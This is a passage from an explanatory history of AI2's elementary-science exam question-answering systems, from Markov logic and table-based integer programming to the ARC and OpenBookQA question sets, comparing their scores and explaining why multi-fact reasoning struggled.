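Praline beat word matching only on the 68 unseen Regents questions, and by less than one question. On the two larger sets, which had 346 questions in total, word matching got about 24 more right. Khot and colleagues called the two methods statistically similar, with a slight edge for word matching. Their preprint from two months earlier, *Markov Logic Networks for Natural Language Question Answering* (2015), reported a score of around 55% for simple word overlap.

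In 2016, Clark and colleagues at AI2 judged the MLN work more harshly, writing that it had not improved on text search. They reported that their combined system scored 71.3%, 23.8 points above the MLN method. That puts the MLN method at 47.5%, 11 points below the IR solver on the same exams. The gap is large enough to be significant on 129 questions, although the IR solver also had far more text to search.

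### Were the rules to blame?

Khot and colleagues thought the extracted rules were too noisy and incomplete for reasoning over them to help. They suggested that a more flexible model is also more easily misled by errors in its input. They also said Praline had no good way to tell which words in a rule mattered most, so in practice its flexible matching came close to plain word matching. They had set the weights by hand, too. Learning them from exams is difficult because an answer key gives only the right option, not the right word matches or chain of rules.

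Missing facts alone can't explain the result, because the baseline lacked the same facts. If the 47,000 sentences contained nothing about fur, both methods would fail on the fox question. Incomplete rules could hurt Praline more only if it needed more of them to be correct at the same time.

Rules may have done no better partly because many questions require several facts, and a program missing any one of them can't complete the inference. In *What's in an Explanation?*, Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2016) studied 432 exam questions for grades 3 to 5 from 14 US states and judged that 77% required complex inference instead of retrieval. They also wrote explanations for 363 of the answers, averaging about four sentences each. Their explanation of why heat melts an ice cube has five: ice is solid, melting turns a solid into a liquid, heating makes solids melt, to heat something is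 to add heat to it, and heat is one form of energy. If a program needs four such facts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being among its rules in usable form, it will have all four only 41% of the time. Word matching can often succeed with one sentence that contains "melting" and "heat".

These explanations spell out every step, including many that a person would skip, so they probably overstate how many steps a program needs. Jansen and colleagues also pointed out that a large enough knowledge base would turn many inference questions into lookup questions. But Praline used at most two rules, so it could not work through a question that really needs four facts.

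Noise is a less convincing explanation for the gravity example. The program had analysed both sentences correctly, with "things" as the subject of "fall" and "ball" as the object of "dropped". English has many ways to describe the same event, and rules that copy the grammar of their source sentences vary just as much, so cleaner extraction would not have fixed the problem. Khot and colleagues also identified this problem, and designed Praline to put words first because of it. But loosening the grammar removed much of what distinguished a rule from a list of words.

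Khot and colleagues did not run a test with clean, hand-written rules, which would have shown how much of the trouble came from extraction. Project Halo had shown that hand-encoded knowledge could support good answers, but at great expense. According to Turney, rules and tables for school science tend to be unreliable if a program extracts them and laborious if people write them. A later AI2 solver that used partly hand-built tables beat the MLN solver by 14 points, though it also reasoned differently.

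### Between rules and word matching

Other researchers tried methods that were less strict than logical rules but used more information than word matching. *Answering Elementary Science Questions by Constructing Coherent Scenes using Background Knowledge* (Li and Clark, 2015) uses three existing databases with about 2.6 million simple relations, such as "animal eats food". Given "Animals get energy for growth and repair from", the program starts with the question's main words and adds related words such as "protein" and "organism". For each answer option, it then adds the option and removes weakly connected words. It picks the option with the strongest connections. In Li and Clark's slides, "food" scores 96,787 and "air" 11,652.

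The tests covered only questions with one-word options. On 197 5th-grade questions, the program scored 55.2%, against 29.2% for AI2's 2014 rule-proving program and 30.1% for a mixture of search and language statistics. On 23 Regents questions, it was level with the rule-prover. A version that added no related words and pruned nothing still scored 50.3% on the 5th-grade questions, so most of the gain came from linking each option directly to the question's words. The program ignored word order, so it struggled to tell condensation from evaporation when a question asked about a gas changing to a liquid.

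*Science Question Answering using Instructional Materials* (Sachan, Dubey and Xing, 2016) describes a program that learns its weights from an answer key without being told which passage is right. For each option, it searches for the best passage by choosing a textbook, a chapter, a section and a few sentences, then matching words in the sentences with words in the option. It adjusts its weights until the correct option's best passage outscores those of the wrong options. It also trained on 1,369 review questions from the textbooks, for which the right section is known. On 500 questions from the Allen AI Science Challenge's training set, it scored 47.8%, against 40.0% for a Lucene search. Word matching was its most valuable part, and without it the score fell to 39.7%. The contest winner's search features alone reached about 55% on questions from the same collection, with a larger and better-chosen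 corpus.

*Combining Natural Logic and Shallow Reasoning for Question Answering* (Angeli, Nayak and Manning, 2016) uses natural logic, the sentence-editing method that the Bangalore contest team had also tried. Natural logic works on sentences directly, without translating them into rules. It can turn "The cat ate a mouse" into "The carnivores eat animals" by replacing words with more general ones, and so refute "No carnivores eat animals". The program searches a large text collection for a sentence that it can edit into the answer. It often finds none, so it also uses a classifier that counts matching phrases. The test was 68 Regents questions, apparently the same ones used to test Praline. Search alone scored 42% with a study guide of 1,200 sentences and 58% with a collection of about 820,000. Adding natural logic and the classifier raised the score to 67%, a gain of nine points, compared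 with 16 from the larger collection.

Angeli and colleagues warned against reading much into 68 questions. On a harder set of 250, the lead over search shrank to three questions (48.0% against 46.8%). AI2's PMI solver scored 54.8% on that set.

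## What did tables, fact triples and optimisation add?

TableILP, by Khashabi and colleagues, beat the MLN method by 14 points. It stored facts in tables and searched for the rows that best connected a question to one of its options. It scored 61.5% on the 129 held-out 4th-grade Regents questions, about the same as IR and PMI. It was more useful in combination with them, because it got different questions right.

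### Finding New York's longest day

One Regents question asks which month has the longest period of daylight in New York State: June, March, December or September. If no text states the answer, a program can work it out from three facts. New York is in the northern hemisphere, the longest day falls on the summer solstice, and the northern summer solstice is in June.

TableILP keeps such facts in tables whose columns have fixed meanings. One table pairs countries with hemispheres. Another has columns for hemisphere, orbital event and month, with rows such as North, Summer Solstice, June. The cells contain ordinary phrases, so the program has to match "Northern" in one table with "North" in another. It uses WordNet to score how well each pair of phrases matches, from 0 to 1.

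AI2 staff chose the tables and their columns using the syllabus, study guides and practice questions. They filled 65 tables with about 5,000 rows, partly by hand and partly with a tool that searched science texts for more examples of a relation. Four more tables held about 2,600 simple subject-verb-object facts that a program had extracted automatically.

For each question, TableILP picks seven relevant tables and up to 20 rows from each. It then looks for the best support graph, a network of matching phrases that runs from the question through table cells to one answer option. It finds this graph by integer linear programming (ILP), which means maximising a weighted sum over whole-number variables subject to linear constraints. In simplified form, the sum is:

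Σₑ w(e) y(e) + Σₙ c(n) x(n)

Each variable is 1 if the graph uses the item it stands for and 0 if it doesn't. The variable y(e) stands for a match between two phrases, and w(e) is the weight of that match. The variable x(n) stands for a row, a table or a part of the question, and c(n) is its fixed reward or penalty. Using a part of the question adds 0.3 to the score, while using a row subtracts 1, so an extra row has to bring in enough matches to make up for its penalty.

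Here is an invented version of the daylight question. Each match with the question or an option adds its strength to the score, each link between two tables adds 1, and each row used subtracts 1. The example leaves out the solver's smaller terms and its penalty for each table.

| Option | Rows in the support graph | Matches | Links | Rows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | New York is in the north; the summer solstice has the longest day; the northern summer solstice is in June | 2.9 | 2 | −3 | 1.9 |
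| December | New York is in the north; the northern winter solstice is in December | 2.0 | 1 | −2 | 1.0 |
| December | The summer solstice has the longest day; the southern summer solstice is in December | 1.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.9 |

December can connect to New York or to the longest day, but only June connects to both.

Constraints determine which graphs count as valid support. Two of them are:

- Σₘ x(aₘ) = 1, where aₘ is an answer option. The graph must use exactly one option.
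- Σⱼ x(rᵢⱼ) ≤ 4 for every table i, where rᵢⱼ is row j of that table. The graph may use at most four rows from any one table.

Other constraints limit the graph to four tables and each question word to two matching cells. Without such limits, the solver could raise its total by adding many weak matches. The solver can link two tables only through columns that the builders marked as compatible.

The columns also help with the direction of a change, which word matching handles badly. One question asks for a way to change water from a liquid to a solid, and two of the options are decreasing and increasing the temperature. The table's rows for melting and freezing both contain "liquid" and "solid". Because the builders had labelled one column as the starting state and another as the final state, the solver can look for phrases such as "a liquid to a solid" in the question and prefer the row with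 the states in that order.

TableILP took about four seconds to answer a question using some 140 rows, while Praline had needed 17 with one rule per option.

### What the tables contributed

Khashabi and colleagues also gave the rows to a text-search program as plain sentences, and switched off parts of TableILP one at a time.

| Method | Score on 129 held-out 4th-grade Regents questions |
|---|---|
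| TableILP | 61.5% |
| TableILP without column relations | 55.6% |
| TableILP without the automatically extracted tables | 52.3% |
| Text search over the same tables | 51.2% |
| TableILP limited to one row | 51.0% |
| TableILP with word overlap instead of WordNet | 50.5% |
| MLN solver | 47.5% |

TableILP scored 10.3 points higher than search on the same tables. This exceeds the 9-point threshold for significance on these questions, so arranging the facts in columns and combining them did help. Removing column relations lowered the score by 5.9 points, which is below the threshold.

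The one-row result seems to show that combining facts matters, but not that chaining them does. A support graph used an average of 2.3 rows from only 1.3 tables. Usually the solver was collecting parallel evidence from one table. For example, to answer what sleet, rain, snow and hail are forms of, it could use four rows of a weather table that each list one of them as precipitation. The daylight question, which needs a chain across tables, was not typical.

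Jansen and colleagues found a similar advantage on 212 questions for grades 3 to 5, using a larger set of about 100 tables. TableILP scored 54%, while a search program that learned to rank answers scored 43% on the same tables. TableILP did better on questions about causes (60% against 40%) and questions that ask for an example of something (70% against 48%), but it answered about three fewer of the 26 process questions correctly. The researchers had left out questions that were hard to explain in sentences, such as spatial and mathematical ones, so the set was somewhat easier than the exams it came from.

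The Regents scores also depended on how well the tables fitted the exam. AI2 had designed the tables partly from the 108 development questions, and TableILP's score fell about twice as much as IR's or PMI's between those questions and the held-out ones. Harder exams in the held-out years could explain about half of TableILP's drop, and the rest probably occurred because the tables covered the development questions unusually well.

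### Changing the wrong options

The same researchers tested whether changes that would make a question easier for a person could mislead the solvers. They searched the Web for the text of each of the 108 development questions and replaced its three wrong options with words that appeared most often in the results. The options for the daylight question became "eastern", "June", "history" and "years". A child could choose "June" without knowing any astronomy, because it is the only month. The researchers made ten versions of each question, 1,080 in all.

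| Solver | Original questions | Altered questions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableILP | 85.0% | 74.5% | 12% |
| IR | 70.7% | 56.9% | 20% |
| PMI | 73.6% | 49.2% | 33% |

PMI's score fell the most because the new options were chosen to be words that appear near the question's words. TableILP can match "month" in the question with a column heading, which favours "June", but it too was imperfect at identifying what kind of answer a question needs. In a random sample, only 3% of the altered questions had gained a second option that was arguably correct, so faulty questions explain little of the drop in scores.

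TableILP had an advantage in this test because its tables were built partly from these questions and so probably contained the facts it needed. The team did not repeat the experiment on the held-out questions. It also didn't test another change it had described as desirable, replacing New York with New Zealand, where the longest day is in December. That would have shown whether the solver could reach a different answer when the facts changed, while the altered options showed only how easily an irrelevant word could lead it to a wrong one.

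### Adding the solvers together

Excluding ties, PMI got 50 of the 129 held-out questions wrong. TableILP answered 27 of those correctly, compared with about 12 or 13 expected from guessing. On the 52 questions that IR missed, TableILP scored 47.6%. A program that chose the right solver for each question could therefore outperform all of them.

Khashabi and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the solvers. They trained it on the development questions to weight each solver's scores, along with features of the support graph, such as how many parts of the question the graph covered.

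| Solvers | Score on the 129 held-out questions |
|---|---|
| TableILP and IR | 66.1% |
| TableILP and PMI | 67.6% |
| TableILP, IR and PMI | 69.0% |

The full combination scored 10.5 points higher than IR alone, a significant gain, and 8.3 points higher than PMI alone, just short of the 9-point threshold for significance. The team gave no score for IR and PMI without TableILP, so some of the improvement may come from combining those two.

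Clark and colleagues' ensemble of IR, PMI, a rule-based solver and an early version of TableILP scored 71.3% and got three more questions right than the ensemble of IR, PMI and the improved TableILP. The early version scored only 43.8% by itself, less than the MLN solver, while the improved version scored 61.5%. The two ensembles had different members, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even a weak solver can help an ensemble if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

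### Triples in place of tables

Building tables by hand repeated, on a smaller scale, the problem that had stopped Project Halo. The next solver, TupleInf, described in *Answering Complex Questions Using Open Information Extraction* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2017), did not use tables. It used software that turns sentences into short facts of the form (subject; predicate; object). The software doesn't need a list of relations in advance, so it works on any text.

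A 4th-grade question from Alaska asks which object in the solar system reflects light and is a satellite that orbits around one planet. The options are Earth, Mercury, the Sun and the Moon. A program can answer it by combining separate triples, such as (Moon; reflects; light) and (Moon; orbits; around one planet).

TupleInf had far more facts to choose from than TableILP, but they were much messier. For each option of every training question, it searched AI2's corpus, took the top 200 sentences and extracted triples from them. For each new question, it chose 50 of these triples and extracted up to 50 more from freshly retrieved sentences. It skipped long sentences and any containing "not" or "except", because triples from these tended to be misleading.

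The ILP model was simpler than TableILP's. Every triple in the support graph had to connect to both the question and the chosen option, with its subject making at least one of the connections. Word order also mattered, so (Planet; orbit; Sun) would not support an answer about something that orbits a planet. The solver gave more weight to words near the end of a question because they often indicate what is being asked.

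The comparison with TableILP used a much larger set of 1,304 4th-grade questions, both Regents and licensed, and 282 8th-grade questions from several states.

| Solver | 4th grade, 1,304 questions | 8th grade, 282 questions |
|---|---|---|
| TableILP | 39.9% | 34.1% |
| TupleInf | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| IR | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| TableILP and IR | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| TupleInf and IR | 55.3% | 55.1% |

TupleInf beat TableILP by 11.8 points on the 4th-grade questions and by 17.5 on the 8th-grade ones. When Khot and colleagues gave both solvers the same tables and stored triples, TupleInf's lead fell to 5.4 points in 4th grade and 10.1 in 8th grade. Much of its advantage therefore came from better knowledge for these questions, and the rest from how it used that knowledge.

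TableILP's score fell by 21.6 points from the 129 Regents questions to the larger 4th-grade set, while the plain-text solvers IR and PMI fell by 6.5 and 6.6 points. TableILP's tables had been made for one state's exam and did not transfer well to others.

TupleInf did transfer, but it was no better than IR on either set. In 4th grade, PMI alone scored 54.1%, more than either of them. The best 4th-grade combination was TupleInf, IR and PMI, with 58.2%. Replacing TupleInf with TableILP lowered the score to 56.7%, or about 20 fewer correct answers on 1,304 questions.

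Some of TupleInf's errors came from the triples themselves. IR answered a question about separating salt from water because its corpus contained an instruction to do so by evaporating the water. The extraction software could not make a triple from an instruction, which has no stated subject, so TupleInf did not have this fact. When asked which gas humans need to breathe to live, TupleInf chose carbon dioxide because it matched "breathe" with the triple (humans; breathe out; carbon dioxide). TupleInf could not work out the answers to other questions, such as what would happen to deer if people cut down their forest. To answer that, a program needs to represent a situation and then work out how it would change.

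### Several analyses of the same sentence

Part of this information loss happened because TupleInf analysed sentences in only one way. *Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2018) presented SemanticILP as a generalisation of both earlier solvers. SemanticILP used several kinds of analysis, all supplied by existing language-processing tools. Some identified who did what to whom, and others found which words referred to the same thing or worked out the grammatical structure.

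The SemanticILP paper opens with an example about football. The question is whom Chelsea bought this season. The text says that another club purchased Neymar this season and that "Morata, the recent acquisition by Chelsea" will play tomorrow. BiDAF, a neural network trained on over 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, chose Neymar, whose name appeared near "purchased" and "this season". SemanticILP could connect "acquisition" with "purchase", and use the comma and the word "by" to work out that Morata was the player and Chelsea the buyer.

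For science questions, the program retrieved eight sentences, ran the tools on them and searched for the best support graph. Its scoring formula was:

score(G) = Σᵥ w(v) + Σₑ w(e) − Σ_c w_c · 1{c is violated}

The first two terms add up the weights of the nodes v and links e in the graph G. The last term subtracts a penalty w_c for each preference c that the graph breaks, such as a preference against using too many sentences. Like TableILP, the solver also had rules that no graph could break.

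| Test set | IR | TupleInf | BiDAF, trained further on exam questions | SemanticILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th-grade Regents, 129 questions | 59.3% | 61.4% | 53.1% | 67.6% |
| 8th-grade Regents, 144 questions | 64.2% | 61.3% | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| 4th grade, several states, 339 questions | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| 8th grade, several states, 282 questions | 52.8% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 55.9% |

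(IR's score on the 129 Regents questions is one question higher than in 2016. TupleInf's 61.4% there came from a version that had AI2's tables as well as triples.)

SemanticILP came first on all four sets, leading the next-best solver by 1.8 to 6.2 points. Its largest lead, on the 129 questions, is under the 9-point threshold, and the sets aren't independent, because the larger ones expand on the Regents sets. SemanticILP was probably a little better than its rivals. But after AI2 had spent several years on reasoning programs, the best of them beat text search by two or three questions out of 144 on the 8th-grade Regents questions.

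Khashabi and colleagues argued against the growing practice of collecting a huge set of questions and training one network to learn everything from it. They preferred to reuse general-purpose tools that others had trained, because science exams supplied only hundreds or a few thousand questions. BiDAF's mixed results supported their point about small data. Aristo's later language models also got most of their training outside the exams, but they learned from raw text and used no hand-designed graph or constraints.

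### Why chains of facts went wrong

The daylight question needs three facts in a chain, and many questions seem to need more. The explanations that Jansen and colleagues wrote in 2016 averaged about four sentences. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) is a larger collection that covers 1,680 questions for grades 3 to 5, and its explanations average 6.3 facts.

These counts depend on how much the reader already knows. One question asks which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A teacher needs only the fact that bark protects the tree. A 4th grader may also need to know that thicker things resist damage better, and a small child may need to be told that fire harms living things and that a tree is a living thing. WorldTree's explanations are written for the level of a five-year-old or below. Some of their sentences only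 connect two words, such as "to add means to increase". Six facts is therefore an estimate for a program with almost no everyday knowledge, and is too high for a person.

Programs of the time could rarely combine more than two facts usefully. As a chain of facts gets longer, it becomes more likely to include one that shares a word with the previous fact but is irrelevant to the question, a problem researchers call semantic drift. A program working out whether apples are a kind of fruit might pick up a sentence about Apple computers, and every fact it added after that would be about the wrong subject.

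*Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs* (Jansen, 2018) measured how often a shared word is a good link between sentences. For 14 exam questions that needed inference, the study found pairs of sentences in which one shared a word with the question and the other with the correct answer. The two sentences also had to share another word with each other. Human raters made 9,784 judgements of how much each sentence would help to explain the answer. For a question about the purpose of a peach tree's flowers, a sentence about how flowers help plants reproduce was useful, while one about the lifespan of worker bees was off topic.

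| Source of the sentences | Number of sentences | Pairs in which both sentences were highly useful |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations written for such exam questions | 1,364 | 13.4% |
| Two study guides | 2,503 | 3.0% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 848,920 | 0.04% |

A bigger corpus made chaining harder. More text usually helps a solver like IR, which needs one good sentence, because that sentence is more likely to be there. But a program that builds chains also has to avoid bad links, which increase much faster than good ones as the corpus grows. Requiring two shared words between the sentences raised the study-guide figure to 12.5%, but left fewer pairs to choose from.

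Extrapolating from these figures, Jansen estimated the odds of assembling a useful chain of four facts by chance at about 1 in 187,000 with the study guides and 1 in 17 million with Simple English Wikipedia. Solvers do better than chance because they weigh how strongly phrases match and can reject unlikely links. They still have to filter out many bad links, and the AI2 programs did this partly by avoiding long chains. TableILP could link two tables only through columns that people had approved, and TupleInf did not chain at all. Khot and colleagues left it to future work to learn reliable rules for connecting triples.

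There may also be a limit that better filtering cannot remove. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (2019) models multi-hop reasoning with two graphs. One contains concepts and their true relations. The program has only the other, a graph of words in which one concept may have several names, one word may stand for several concepts, and some links are missing or false. From this it must decide whether two concepts are really connected. With little noise, this is possible over a few steps. With moderately more noise, the paper proves that it becomes impossible once the distance between the concepts reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of concepts, which is short even in a very large graph. The paper suggests using richer representations, so that an answer takes fewer steps. TableILP's rows did this to some extent, because a single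 row could hold a hemisphere, an event and a month, where triples would need several links.

Drift remained a problem after 2019. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021) reported that drift becomes more likely as explanations get longer. It tested SCAR, a system that rebuilds explanations of science answers using two kinds of evidence to choose each fact. On explanations of six or more facts, using both kinds was more stable than using either alone.

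## What did the harder question set of 2018 expose?

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), released in March 2018, included a set of 2,590 questions that text search and word statistics had both answered incorrectly. On these questions, neural networks that were among the best on other language tests scored about the same as guessing. By 2019, the better systems without a large pretrained language model had reached about 37%.

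### How AI2 built ARC

Text search alone could answer about 60% of 4th-grade Regents questions, so a program's total score could rise without any progress on the other 40%. Clark and colleagues worried that this was pushing researchers towards small improvements in search. They spent several months collecting 7,787 NDMC questions for grades 3 to 9 from 21 sources. Most of the sources were state tests, but about two thirds of the questions (5,128) came from one company that AI2 did not name.

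They then ran the IR and PMI solvers on every question, using the corpus of 50 billion tokens from the Web. The 5,197 questions that at least one solver answered correctly became the Easy set, and the 2,590 that both got wrong became the Challenge set.

One Easy question asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. Several sentences in the corpus state the answer, and "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often, so both solvers got it right. A Challenge question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. No sentence in the corpus says that luster can be determined by looking, and "mineral" is strongly associated with the wrong answer, "hardness".

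The two sets have almost the same mix of grades, with 8th-grade questions making up 41% of each, so the programs did not fail mainly on questions for older children. The source of a question mattered more, with 20% of the Regents questions ending up in the Challenge set compared with 34% of the rest. This fits the earlier evidence that Regents questions were easier for programs.

### What the filter selects

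The filter removes questions that two particular methods could answer from one corpus. It doesn't test whether a question needs reasoning, and Clark and colleagues acknowledged that it only approximates difficulty. One Challenge question asks which element makes up most of the air we breathe. A pupil who has learned that it is nitrogen needs no further inference. Methods based on word statistics probably get it wrong because texts about breathing mention oxygen so often.

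Luck also affected the split. Two random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 44% of the time, so the Easy set probably contains many questions that neither solver had a real basis for answering.

The IR solver's scores also depended on its corpus. AI2 released the questions with the ARC Corpus, 14 million science-related sentences from the Web. When the solver searched this corpus instead, its score on the Easy test questions fell from 74.5% to 62.6%, and its score on the Challenge ones rose from almost zero to 20.3%, which is still below chance. The filter had kept questions in which a wrong option matched the text better than the right one, so any program that works like the IR solver tends to pick wrong options on them.

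People often treat the Challenge set as a test of reasoning. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists it as a "reasoning-intensive" benchmark, though the same passage describes its questions as hard for retrieval and word co-occurrence methods.

### Did people agree on what the questions need?

Clark and colleagues sorted 100 Challenge questions by the knowledge and reasoning they seemed to need, but did not report how consistent the labels were. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) wrote fuller definitions in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* and had at least three of their ten annotators label each of 192 Challenge questions. The annotators chose from seven types of knowledge, such as definitions, causes and experiments, and nine types of reasoning, such as comparison,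 and ranked their choices by importance. Basic facts were the most common type of knowledge, ranked first for about 40% of the questions.

To measure agreement, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave a question the same first label, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. For knowledge, P was about 0.50 and Pₑ about 0.23, so κ was 0.34, which is moderate agreement. All the annotators agreed on 64 of the 192 questions.

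For reasoning, the annotators all agreed on only 27 questions. Boratko and colleagues reported a κ of −0.683, which would mean that annotators agreed far less often than expected by chance. That figure is probably a mistake. Recalculating κ from their published counts gives the reported 0.34 for knowledge but about 0.21 for reasoning, which is weak agreement, though better than chance.

Annotators agreed especially poorly on multi-hop reasoning, which means combining two or more facts. At least one annotator ranked it first for 45 questions, a majority did so for only six, and all of them did so for none. Part of the disagreement arose because annotators were instructed to prefer most other labels where those applied.

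Boratko and colleagues also gave an example in which the type of reasoning needed depends on the available text. The question is how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. If the text includes the fact that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, a program only has to match the wording. If the text includes this fact only for plants, the program also needs the fact that trees are plants.

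### Neural networks at chance level

Clark and colleagues tested three neural networks that had done well on other datasets. DecompAttn was a leading model on SNLI, a set of over 550,000 sentence pairs that tests textual entailment. DGEM led on SciTail, a similar set of 27,000 pairs about science. BiDAF was a leading model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which every question comes with a passage containing the answer.

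None of these models could take exam questions directly. For the two entailment models, a program combined each question and option into a statement. For example, it turned a question about what plants produce into "Plants produce" followed by the option. The program then searched the ARC Corpus and kept the eight best-matching sentences across all four options. The model estimated how strongly each sentence implied its statement, and the program chose the option with the highest single score. BiDAF received the same sentences as one paragraph and selected a phrase from it, and the program chose the option that overlapped most with that phrase.

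| Solver | Challenge test set, 1,172 questions | Easy test set, 2,376 questions |
|---|---|---|
| IR, searching the ARC Corpus | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| TupleInf | 23.8% | 60.8% |
| DecompAttn | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| BiDAF | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| TableILP | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| DGEM | 27.1% | 59.0% |

The margin of error on the Challenge set is about 2.5 points either way, so none of these solvers did significantly better than guessing. On the Easy set, all three neural networks scored lower than the plain search that supplied their sentences. TableILP, whose tables transferred poorly beyond New York's exam, scored low on both sets.

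### Why they failed

Most of the solvers began with a text search, which tends to return sentences that closely resemble the question. One Challenge question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. The ARC Corpus has few sentences that connect the two directly. Some describe competition with livestock as a threat to a species, and others describe threats as a trigger for the response. Each matches only part of the query, so a sentence that repeats more of the question's words can rank higher.

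Clark and colleagues informally estimated from a sample that the ARC Corpus mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions, though a relevant sentence may fall well short of answering the question. Boratko and colleagues tested how much a program would improve with more useful sentences. Their annotators wrote their own search queries and marked the useful results for 47 questions. With these sentences, DrQA, an existing reading-comprehension program, answered 27 questions correctly, compared with 7 when it used sentences from an ordinary search. The annotators could check the right answer while searching, so their sentences were probably better than an automatic search could find.

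ARC also had few training questions, 3,370 in all, and only 1,119 of them were from the Challenge set. *Learning to Attend On Essential Terms* (Ni, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared this with about 100,000 questions in SQuAD and 650,000 in TriviaQA. Researchers therefore trained their networks mostly on other data and hoped the skills would transfer. But SNLI's sentences come from photo captions, and a model trained on SQuAD has always been given a passage containing the answer.

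### Better training data and better searches

Pîrtoacă, Rebedea and Rușeți (2018), in *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models*, trained models on several of these larger sets. They trained one version of BiDAF on SQuAD, which they made multiple-choice by using the answers to other questions about the same passage as wrong options. They trained three more on entailment data, then fine-tuned all four on science questions. A small network combined their scores with a search score.

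The combined system scored 26.9% on the Challenge test set, not clearly better than guessing, and its search component alone scored 23.8%. On the Easy set, both scored 61.1%, and none of the four networks reached 33% alone. Pîrtoacă and colleagues found that for about half of the Challenge questions the system got wrong, the retrieved text did not contain enough information to answer them.

Other teams worked on the search query. Ni and colleagues trained a network to pick out a question's essential words, using about 2,200 science questions in which people had rated the importance of each word. For a question asking what an object is made of if it is attracted to a magnet, the annotators gave "attracted" and "magnet" the top rating. For each answer option, the program searched using only that option and the essential words. A second network then read the results and compared the options.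 The program scored 36.6% on the Challenge test set, the highest on ARC's public leaderboard in September 2018.

Musa, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge*, used the same ratings to shorten queries. For a question about how heat moved from a cup of tea to a spoon, one version kept only "tea heat tea transferred". Other versions also used ConceptNet, a large database of everyday relations between concepts. An entailment model trained on SciTail then evaluated the retrieved sentences.

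Musa and colleagues' best system scored 33.2% on the Challenge test set, but most of its gain over the baselines came from a simpler change in how it selected evidence. AI2's method kept the eight best sentences across all four options, so one option could take most of the places and leave another with no evidence. Keeping the two best sentences for each option instead raised the score with unshortened questions from 25.1% to 31.6%. Shortening the queries added less than two points. On the Easy test set, the system scored 52.2%, about 10 points less than plain search.

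The ConceptNet versions did better on the development set, where the best scored 34.2% against 32.0% without ConceptNet, but worse on the test set, at 31.7% against 33.2%. The development set has only 299 questions, so its margin of error is more than 5 points either way, and a two-point gain there is weak evidence.

### OpenBookQA

AI2 researchers also built a question set to test the skill of combining a science fact with everyday knowledge. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) described it in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* and named it OpenBookQA, after exams in which students may consult a book. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, such as "metals conduct electricity". Answering the question in the paper's title also requires the everyday knowledge that a suit of armor is made of metal.

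Paid online workers wrote the questions. Each worker received one fact from the book, thought of a second, commonly known fact to combine with it, and wrote a question with four options. The worker then checked the question against the IR solver and Turney's term-based solver, and had to rewrite it if either answered correctly. Five other people tried each question, and it stayed in the set only if at least four answered correctly. This left 5,957 of 8,140 questions.

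Mihaylov and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 92%. Because they had used five people's answers to choose the questions, they also collected new answers to 100 of the test questions, and 91.6% of those answers were correct.

| Method | Score on the 500 test questions |
|---|---|
| TupleInf | 17.9% |
| PMI | 21.2% |
| TableILP | 23.4% |
| DGEM | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Small neural network that saw only the options | 49.6% |
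| Small neural network that compared the question with the options | 50.2% |
| Neural network given the fact from the book | 55.8% |
| Neural network given both of the question writer's facts | 76.9% |
| People | 91.7% |

AI2's existing solvers scored no better than guessing, partly because the workers had rejected any question that similar methods could answer. But a small network that saw only the answer options got half the questions right. It had learned what right answers usually look like from the options in the 4,957 training questions. People find it hard to invent convincing wrong options, and one like "flying cats" is rarely right. Rejecting questions that search could answer had not removed these clues.

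In the last two neural rows, supplying the fact from the book added about 5 points, and adding the writer's second fact took the score to 76.9%. A program with perfect retrieval might still fall well short of people, although many of the second facts were incomplete or only loosely related to the question. Some may also have helped too much. For example, "steel is made of metal" shares the word "steel" with the correct option, "a steel spoon", so a program could choose that option by matching words.

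The network that compared questions with options also scored 33.9% on ARC's Challenge test set without retrieving any text. Musa and colleagues' system, which searched 14 million sentences, scored slightly lower. Some of the progress on ARC may therefore have come from learning patterns in the questions and options instead of using evidence.

### Multee

In early 2019, researchers at Stony Brook University and AI2 tried a better way of combining the retrieved sentences. Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, started from the problem that entailment models compare two sentences, while an exam question may need several sentences together. There were two obvious ways round this:

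- Score each sentence Pᵢ separately against the statement H, and take the highest score: maxᵢ f(Pᵢ, H). This fails if no single sentence implies the answer.
- Join all the sentences into one text P and score that: f(P, H). This lets irrelevant sentences interfere with the useful ones.

The Multee system first uses an entailment model to give each sentence a weight αᵢ for its relevance to the statement, with the weights adding up to 1. It then runs the same kind of model on every sentence and combines the internal results, instead of only the final scores. At the last layer, it computes the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ, where the vector xᵢ represents the comparison between sentence i and the statement. At an earlier layer, it scales the links between words in each sentence and words in the statement by that sentence's weight, so that less relevant sentences count for less. A final network turns both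 results into one score for the option.

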